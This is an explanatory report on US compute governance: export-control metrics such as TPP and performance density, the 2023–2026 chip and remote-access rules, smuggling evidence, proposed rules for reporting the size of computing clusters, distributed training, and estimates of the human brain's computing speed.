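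Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit speed to 1 TFLOP/s. This made the chip nearly useless for the simulations that had worried the government in the 1990s, but it did not change the chip's TPP, which counts only the highest result.

In its October 2023 rule, BIS dropped the condition on link speed. A TPP of 4,800 was then enough by itself to put a data-centre chip under control, and the A800 and H800 both needed licences.

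### Performance density and consumer chips

With link speed gone, a buyer might have avoided the limit by ordering a larger number of smaller chips, each just under 4,800, and joining them together. The 2023 rule therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The H100's die is 814 square millimetres, so the chip's performance density is about 19.4. Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, which prevents a designer from lowering the performance density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors. A buyer of chips with low performance density has to pay for more silicon, more packaging and usually more electricity to get the same total speed.

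BIS combined the two measures into several bands. For sales to China they worked as follows:

| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Treatment in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 4,800 or more | any | Licence, normally refused |
| Data centre | 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| Data centre | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which may require a licence |
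| Data centre | 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which may require a licence |
| Consumer | 4,800 or more | any | Advance notice to BIS, which may require a licence |
| Consumer | below 4,800 | any | No licence |

The consumer rows exist because graphics cards for video games do much the same arithmetic as AI chips. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia disabled about a ninth of its processing cores and sold the result in China as the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700, 2% below the limit.

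A gaming card's treatment depends on whether its maker "designed or marketed" it for data centres, which cannot be determined by measuring the chip. The RTX 4090D has a performance density of about 7.7, so if Nvidia had sold the same silicon for servers, it would have fallen into the second row of the table and needed a licence that BIS normally refuses. The distinction spares gamers and shops a lot of paperwork, but it does not let the government stop a buyer from filling a server room with gaming cards. These cards are poor substitutes for data-centre chips in large training runs because they have less memory and slow links, but they can run many trained models quite well.

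### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, a data-centre chip that has the H100's full-sized die with most of the arithmetic capacity turned off. It performs 148 TFLOP/s in 16-bit work, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its performance density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. The large die lowers this figure because the formula counts the area of circuits that are turned off.

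The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, at 4,000 GB/s against 3,350 GB/s, and its links to other chips match the H100's 900 GB/s. The 2023 formula did not restrict either speed, and the H20 was better for some work than the H100, which BIS had banned.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is generating text for one user, since the chip has to fetch every parameter for each token. An ordinary model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes, so memory sets an upper limit on speed:

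H100: 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

H20: 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

The H20 generates text about a fifth faster than the H100 when few users share a chip, even though the H100 has nearly seven times the arithmetic capacity. With 16-bit parameters, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at roughly 37 simultaneous requests, and the H100 is faster from about 45. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip must also fetch stored information about each user's text, which batching does not let users share. The H100 is much faster at reading a long prompt, because the chip processes many tokens at a time.

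This distinction became more important after 2024, when developers began to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. These models generate many more tokens per question. They also generate large amounts of text during training, as they attempt problems and are rewarded for good solutions, so faster memory helps with building models as well as running them.

BIS first controlled memory as a separate product in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. It divided a stack's bandwidth by its area and set a limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A typical stack of the kind used with the H100 reaches about 7. The limit made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, but it did not apply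 to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any other chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. It did not change the published TPP formula. That summer it reversed itself and agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

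### The January 2026 rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into the regulations. For some chips, it replaced the presumption that officials would refuse a licence for China or Macau with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
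|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The two figures are just above those of AMD's MI325X, the H200's strongest competitor in its generation, and well below those of the B200. Each limit closes a gap that the other would leave. If the rule had used TPP alone, a manufacturer could have repeated the H20's design at a higher level, keeping arithmetic speed under the limit and adding the fastest memory available. A bandwidth limit alone would have allowed a chip with modest memory bandwidth and very fast arithmetic, which would suit the parts of training that process many tokens at once.

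The rule also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export. For each product, the total TPP an exporter sent to China could be no more than half the total TPP it sold to American customers. This limit used TPP to measure total shipments as well as individual chips.

From October 2022 to January 2026, the highest TPP that the published rules let exporters send to China without a presumption of refusal rose from 4,800 to 21,000 for chips with fast links. Treated as a single moving limit, it doubled about every 18 months, close to the 17 months for the MTOPS limits between 1994 and 2003. The comparison is loose, since the 4,800 line still decides which chips need a licence, and the H800 had already been legal for part of 2023. But the same pressures applied in both periods. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese AI chip of 2025, had a TPP of roughly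 12,500. Opponents of strict limits could argue that China already had comparable chips, and supporters could reply that Huawei couldn't make nearly enough of them.

### From selling chips to renting them

Chinese companies that could not buy fast chips could still rent them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia or Norway could therefore let Chinese customers use chips that it would have needed a licence to ship to them.

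ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used this route on a large scale. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a British company, Nscale, supplied the chips from a data centre in Norway. Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, was the formal customer and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Two thousand B200s have a combined TPP of about 72 million.

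BIS had tried to limit such totals once before. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have given many countries national quotas in TPP. A typical quota of 790 million TPP over three years would have allowed about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires an exporter to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" volume of computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, more than 20 countries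 are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Officials decide on licence applications case by case.

The rule puts a number on "significant". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, the threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. In H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

758 × 989 TFLOP/s ≈ 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits

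Only about 333 B200s are needed to reach the same threshold. As chips get faster, even fewer will be needed, but the permitted computing speed will stay the same as long as manufacturers keep the relation between precision and speed that TPP assumes.

A customer just under the threshold can still do a lot of training if it can wait. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do 16-bit arithmetic at the same speed as H100s, so 758 H100s could do the same training in about five months. In a year at typical utilisation, they would come close to the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk. The limit hinders frontier companies more, because they use many times more computing and cannot wait for years. It also restricts how many users a Chinese company can serve from one foreign data centre.

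### How the rule assigns capacity to a customer

The new control applies to ByteDance's arrangement because the ultimate parent is Chinese, even though the subsidiary is in Singapore and its chips were in Norway. The rule also covers "direct or indirect" access, including capacity rented through a middleman. The Norwegian chips alone total roughly 72 million TPP, about six times the threshold.

According to Morrison Foerster, the 12 million threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning facilities that act as a single whole by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. A company therefore cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing its chips between buildings, but two sites with the same owner are not necessarily linked. A Chinese developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would be awkward for one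 large training run, which needs fast connections between its chips, but practical for inference or many small experiments.

Whether operators count customers separately or together matters as much. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing supplied to "an entity" and in another to "companies". If an operator counted each customer separately, ten unrelated Chinese firms could each rent 700 H100s in one building and stay under the threshold. If it counted them together, the total would be more than nine times the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and recommends that comments to the government address the threshold and the method of aggregation.

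### Who has to check

The rule's licence requirement applies to the hardware, although some news summaries describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. Chip makers, server companies and data-centre operators need a licence to ship or transfer the chips, or to change their use, when they know what the chips will be used for. US export law counts awareness that a use is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions. BIS expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners.

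The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later starts to supply a Chinese customer above the threshold, the operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original sale. Operators already serving such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face export restrictions.

A chip's TPP is easy to check because the manufacturer publishes its speed, but identifying the customer is harder. Morales reports that Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Officials or suppliers had to trace the owner of the Singaporean company to find out who was using the chips.

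The manufacturer's figures are also less useful when a Chinese company designs its own chip and orders it from a foreign factory. The factory knows the chip's size but may have to rely on the customer to say how fast it will run. Since January 2025, BIS has therefore told factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip. One way to rebut the presumption was for an approved packaging company to confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors, a count it could estimate from the die size and manufacturing process. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption for designers in countries whose companies need a licence for AI chips.

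### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products that online shops display and the posts that social media users see. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. They are also a large business for American chip makers and their customers.

An operator cannot apply this exemption by counting TPP, because recommender systems run on the same chips as language models. A social media company could rent 5,000 H100s to recommend videos and use them at night to train a chatbot. To detect this, someone would need to inspect the software, or at least patterns of memory use and network traffic, which customers have commercial reasons to keep private. This difficulty could arise with ByteDance, which operates one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops advanced language models.

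The rule relies here on contracts and customer declarations, the kind of evidence that GAO found weak in the 1990s. One improvement is that the machine is now in a third country, and its operator is a company that wants to keep buying American chips. Chips with built-in location checks or usage controls might provide stronger evidence, but the rule does not require them.

### Evidence on smuggling

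Smugglers also ship chips to China in breach of the export limits. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there is little direct evidence.

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis has a larger and more recent figure. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If that figure includes cooling and other equipment, it corresponds to about a million H100s, at around 1.4 kilowatts each.

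Part of their evidence is public trade data. China records imports of servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. China lists the country where a product was made, while Taiwan lists the country it shipped to, so servers that travel through Malaysia or Indonesia count as imports from Taiwan in China's data but not as exports to China in Taiwan's. This explains the gap but doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

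Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 in value, which they consider far too high for ordinary machines. They estimate the trade visible in public statistics at no less than about $11 billion in 2026. Price is reasonable evidence of what the shipments contained, but it cannot be used to identify the chip model or determine whether a particular shipment had a licence. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also relies on private sources, and SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the calculation.

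Court cases provide firmer evidence on a smaller scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said people involved replaced Nvidia's labels on the chips with those of an invented company. A TPP limit doesn't stop relabelled chips unless a customs officer can recognise or test them.

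The most prominent current investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone on to China. No court has ruled on these suspicions. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the November rule does not name Megaspeed as its cause, although the rule appeared during the controversy.

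Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s, and that Nvidia now requires its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. High black-market prices mean that banned chips are on sale but scarce. The controls seem to have raised the cost of computing in China considerably without cutting off the supply.

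In response to diversion, the November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters submit monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

### The dispute over the November rule

The main argument for the rule is consistency. If China's military or intelligence services could benefit from a model trained on American chips, it makes little difference whether the chips were in Shanghai or Johor. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that Chinese companies had used such gaps for years. Rented computing is also easier to police than smuggled chips in one respect, because a large data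 centre stays in one place, uses enough electricity to be noticed, and needs loans, spare parts and software updates from companies that respect US law.

The first commercial effects were large. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans. By early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. These effects suggest that companies took the threshold seriously, but the total is a poor measure of the rule's benefit because some of the business would have served harmless customers and delayed projects may still go ahead with licences.

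Critics object to how the government chose the five countries. Bureaucracy Times notes that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion and did not show that new licences would work better than enforcing the old ones. The bureau must also process the additional applications and monthly reports. It did not write the rule, which its announcement credits to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", which matters to operators who had relied on the bureau's advice since 2009.

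Another objection is that the limit may only change where Chinese developers do their work. According to the AIAIAI.FYI summary, SemiAnalysis expects them to train models at home and use foreign data centres for inference. That would still put them at a disadvantage, since training needs the fast, closely linked chips that are scarcest in China. It would also increase demand for Huawei's chips and give Chinese software engineers more reason to make them work well. How far this offsets the rule's benefit depends on how many chips Chinese factories can produce, which is limited more by manufacturing equipment and memory than by TPP.

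A large gap remains inside the United States. Delivering chips to an American data centre is not an export, so Nanos and colleagues observe that a Chinese company may still build a data centre there and use it from abroad. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access, which the November rule can regulate only through the sale and transfer of chips. It had not become law by early December.

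## The US reporting threshold for computing clusters

Export limits do not apply to chips that American companies keep in the United States, which has more AI computing power than any other country. For nearly fifteen months, President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), made large clusters of those chips subject to reporting. Section 4.2 set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for clusters, along with the threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster that met the threshold to report its existence, location and total computing power.

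The department was to write its own definition of a cluster and update it regularly. Until then, a cluster counted if it met all of these conditions:

- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter"
- they were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s"
- together they had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI".

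California's SB 1047 borrowed most of this wording in 2024 but left out the single site.

### What each condition covers

The order counts "integer or floating-point" operations, so it also covers models that run on whole numbers. It defines both kinds of operation as any "mathematical operation or assignment" on such numbers. Chip makers leave assignments, which store values, out of their advertised speeds, so a literal count would not match any published figure. In practice, companies would have multiplied the number of chips by the peak speed on the data sheet.

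The order does not say how many bits the numbers used in the operations should have. The phrase "for training AI" limits the choice to formats that developers can train with, but those formats change over time. A cluster of 60,000 H100s is under the threshold at 16 bits and over it at 8, so it would have crossed the threshold without any new hardware when 8-bit training became practical.

"Transitively connected" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. The definition has to include indirect links because each machine in a large data centre connects to a switch, which connects to further switches, rather than directly to every other machine. The export rules of the 1990s, by contrast, barred manufacturers from adding together the performance of computers on a local network.

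It is less clear where to measure the 100 Gbit/s. Amazon's first H100 servers hold eight chips and have 32 network cards of 100 Gbit/s each. Each server therefore has 3,200 Gbit/s, or 400 per chip, but each card has exactly 100, which is not "over 100". Speed per chip is the most sensible reading, since it largely determines how well the chips can work together, but an operator trying to avoid reporting could have argued for measuring speed per card.

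The order used the same cluster definition when it called for reports on foreign customers of American cloud companies who trained models that might help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own test, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the definition. Requiring both made the test easy to avoid. With 50,000 H100s, about half the cluster threshold, a customer could reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days at 40% utilisation.

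### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS published a revised definition in a proposed rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024).

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One data centre | No condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Peak speed for AI training | 10^20 per second | More than 10^20 per second |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
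| Multiplying and adding in one step | Not mentioned | Two operations |
| Precision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted the higher network speed threshold in its summary of the proposed rule. The change mattered in practice because network equipment usually comes in steps of 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s. Many A100 clusters had 200 Gbit/s per chip, which is above the order's threshold but below the proposed one. H100 clusters typically had 400 Gbit/s, which is above both.

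BIS dropped the single-site condition without explaining why. It kept the phrase "data center networking" in the regulation but did not say whether that includes a cable between two data centres. If it does, a single 400 Gbit/s line would join two sites into one cluster, even though 100,000 chips sharing the line would get only 4 Mbit/s each. Otherwise, dropping the condition changed very little.

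The two new counting rules each removed a factor-of-two ambiguity. Numerical precision can change the count by much more, but BIS did not specify which precision to use, even though its export rules had already addressed the problem through TPP.

### From 101,000 chips to 3,000

The table shows how many chips it takes to reach 10^20 operations per second, not counting speedups from sparsity, which the proposed rule excluded. The R200 belongs to Nvidia's Rubin generation, which comes after the B300's generation.

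| Chip and precision | Peak, trillions per second | Chips needed, to the nearest thousand |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 51,000 |
| B300, 16-bit | 2,250 | 44,000 |
| B300, 4-bit | 13,500 | 7,000 |
| R200, 16-bit | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| R200, 4-bit | 35,000 | 3,000 |

The R200 is about four times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, which reduces the number of chips needed to reach the threshold from 101,000 to 25,000. The further drop to 3,000 comes entirely from using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. A company could argue that 4-bit arithmetic is for inference and should not count, but the table uses the separate 4-bit speed that Nvidia publishes for training.

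If BIS had used TPP, a threshold equivalent to 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits would have been 1.6 billion. About 101,000 H100s or 11,000 R200s reach that total. The threshold would still have covered clusters with fewer chips as chips improved, but a switch to 4-bit numbers would have had far less effect.

Better algorithms also allow a smaller cluster to do the same job. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told BIS that the computation needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months (MIRI (2024)). At that rate, the requirement would have fallen about 27-fold between the order and December 2026. About 3,700 H100s could then train a model as good as one that needed 101,000 in October 2023, in the same time. MIRI therefore wanted BIS to revise its thresholds regularly and expected that BIS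 might have to lower them.

The largest clusters have grown far past 10^20 operations per second, even at 16 bits. The data-centre company Crusoe planned eight buildings for its campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. Each building would hold up to 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips on one network. At the B200's speed, a full building would reach about 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, and the whole campus about 9 × 10^20. At 4 bits, the campus would reach 36 times the threshold. Because a full building would exceed the threshold by itself even at 16 bits, the campus would be covered whether "a single datacenter" means a building or a campus.

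BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024, all of them large technology firms. A threshold that 3,000 chips can reach would cover many more companies, including cloud providers that have never trained a leading model.

### Training across distant sites

Both definitions assume that chips must be on a fast network to train one model together. This is true of conventional training, in which the chips combine their results after every step, typically every few seconds. For a model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each, one full set of updates is 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to cross a 100 Gbit/s link. Two sites joined by such a link would spend most of their time waiting if they exchanged updates after every step.

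The sites can instead train separately for a while and combine their results less often. With one exchange an hour, the same link would be busy less than 1% of the time. But the two copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method for limiting this damage. In January 2025, they reported a version that trained models with billions of parameters to similar quality using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. In April 2026, they described training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

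The largest public training run over ordinary internet connections produced Covenant-72B, released in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about 1/200 of the order's threshold for training runs, so it does not show that a company could train a frontier model this way. Big companies have less need to use ordinary connections because they can pay for fast links. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its new site near Atlanta would share training jobs with one in Wisconsin over a dedicated fibre network.

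Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, is easier to spread out. Most of the work is generating the attempts, and the machines that do this need only an updated copy of the model occasionally. In May 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, using chips in different places connected over the internet.

Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s in each of two cities. Each site can perform fewer than 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, but together they exceed that number. Under the order, the company would have had nothing to report, however fast the link between the cities. Under the proposed rule, it might have had to report if the link was faster than 300 Gbit/s, but it could have avoided this by using a slower link and a training method like DiLoCo. Training would have been less efficient. That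 loss is large compared with the burden of filing a report, but a company might accept it to avoid a ban.

Lowering the link speed in the definition would not help much, because a rule that treated sites connected at 5 Gbit/s as one cluster would also group together many unrelated computers. Counting all the chips one company controls would address the problem more directly. MIRI later proposed a treaty with a far lower limit per cluster, which would make splitting up a large cluster much more awkward.

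### Comments on the proposed rule

Under the proposed rule, companies would have emailed BIS every quarter about any cluster or training run over the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. Mayer Brown put the penalty for failing to report at up to a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine is small compared with the cost of a cluster, but executives would probably have taken the prison term seriously.

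Industry groups objected mainly to the paperwork. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or 333 hours each for 15 companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) called this a vast underestimate and asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports and described 333 hours as the maximum BIS expected (*CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final*, 2024). That figure was the minimum, because five companies sharing the same 5,000 hours would spend 1,000 each.

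The Chamber also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. The draft's introduction said that companies would continue to file but could send a simple notice if nothing had changed. However, the regulation itself applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which does not obviously include continuing to own one.

CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) both wanted a common method for counting computing, and suggested using principles from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies. They were mostly concerned with training totals, but a rate needs a common method just as much, as the range from 3,000 to 101,000 chips shows. SIIA also warned against sending sensitive details by email, because BIS was asking companies for the locations of their most valuable machines and anyone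 who broke into one inbox could have read the reports.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, supported collecting data on the industry but considered computing power a poor measure of risk. It wanted BIS to set thresholds by what models can do. This is a reasonable objection to the threshold for training runs, but capability thresholds are hard to apply to clusters because a new data centre has no model to test. One purpose of the cluster threshold was to help the government identify who could train a large model before anyone had done so.

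Two non-profits thought that the rule required too little information. MIRI wanted an inventory of the chips in each cluster, the speed of the links between them, and the shares of work that went to training and inference. It also wanted data on cloud customers who stayed below the threshold, since they might be dividing their work to avoid it. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment for the Future of Life Institute, proposed a national registry of large clusters. Chip makers would report large sales and data centres would report the chips they held, so that BIS could compare the two. The registry kept the order's single-site definition, but reports from every data centre would have helped BIS notice a cluster divided between cities.

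Such cross-checks would have filled a gap in the rule, which relied on companies to describe their own clusters honestly. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the rule, also allows the government to inspect premises and records, but BIS did not propose routine inspections.

### Why a report and not a ban

The government's stated aim was to learn about the industry. BIS's press release for the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), presented it as a way to assess capabilities relevant to defence. The proposed rule explained that the armed forces and their suppliers would depend on advanced models, so officials needed to know which companies could build them, whether the models were reliable and secure, and what an enemy might do with them. BIS could collect this information without limiting the size of clusters.

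A flawed definition also does less harm in a reporting rule than in a ban. If BIS had decided to count 4-bit operations, the owner of 3,000 R200s would only have had to answer some questions. And BIS would have learned from the reports which chips, formats and networks companies were using, which it would need to know before setting any stricter limit.

Companies already shared some information voluntarily, but they could choose what to share and when. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the rule's main advantage was that it was legally binding and let BIS choose the questions. But a reporting duty cannot itself stop anything, so an official who learned of an alarming cluster from a quarterly email would have needed some other legal power to act on it.

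### After January 2025

BIS collected information under the order through a compulsory survey of AI developers in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. Two days later, Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) said the future of much of the work begun under the order was uncertain. LawAI had thought a court challenge to the reporting rule unlikely and expected the rule to last unless the next administration scrapped it. BIS appears never to have issued a final version of the rule, so there is no general duty in the United States to report a cluster because of its speed.

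A recent bill in Congress bases its reporting threshold on electric power instead. It would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill has a different purpose, but power has some advantages as a measure of size. An electricity meter can record it, and it does not depend on the number format, which can change a count of operations per second sixfold or more. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 50 megawatts supplies about 36,000 H100s, which perform about a third of 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. Newer chips do more with the same power. A cluster of 3,000 R200s, at roughly 3 kilowatts each, could pass 10^20 operations per second at 4 bits using only about 9 megawatts,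 far below the bill's threshold.

The bill dates from November 2026, and Congress has been slow with AI legislation. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had yet reached the House floor.

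## Estimates of the human brain in operations per second

People often compare a figure such as 10^20 operations per second with the human brain because the number is hard to picture on its own. The brain does all the mental work that AI might one day match, so its speed looks like a natural limit. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) estimates the brain's operations per second as one of several human limits that designers could build into an AI system. Anthony Aguirre also uses a brain estimate in his proposed ceiling on running systems.

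The estimates also affect how well any limit could work. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that regulation and monitoring look more promising if human-level AI needs a cluster of thousands of high-end chips than if it can run on very little hardware.

The brain's speed can't be measured directly in floating-point operations per second, because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, thought that neither of the usual computer units suited the brain, and suggested counting operations at synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Most later researchers have taken a more indirect approach and asked how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does.

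The most thorough estimate is in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the figure. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

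### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's signals well enough to reproduce its performance. The brain has about 100 billion neurons (nerve cells), each with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse travels to its synapses, and at each one it raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. The basic estimate is a multiplication:

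synapses × pulses per second at each synapse × operations per pulse = FLOP/s

Low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

High: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

One operation per pulse is enough for the simplest model, in which the computer adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The higher figure of 100 allows for complications, such as a response that builds up and fades over several milliseconds.

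The assumed average firing rate makes a large difference to the estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several earlier estimates used 100 as the average. Carlsmith uses a much lower rate, mainly because of how much energy firing takes. According to one study he cites, an average of 1.8 times per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. With an average of 100, his range would have been 10^16 to 10^19 operations per second.

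A model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 100 billion neurons again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper figure covers the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of how charged particles flow through a neuron's membrane, though he expects many specialists to think that much detail unnecessary. He thinks learning, which changes the strength of synapses, plausibly fits in the same range. He doubts that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread slowly through the tissue, would add much to the total, because they are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary pulses.

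His range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling and learning also depends on the computer doing no work at a synapse between pulses. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. If each synapse is updated 1,000 times a second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and each update takes at least one operation.

Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since estimates of the information stored at a synapse range from a fraction of a bit to about five bits. His figures therefore compare most directly with a chip's speed in 8-bit operations per second.

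He warns that these estimates rest on a poor understanding of how the brain processes information. In one experiment he describes, two researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor that they could observe completely. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processed information. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. But in 2020 no model behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and by 2025 models reproduced only specific behaviours.

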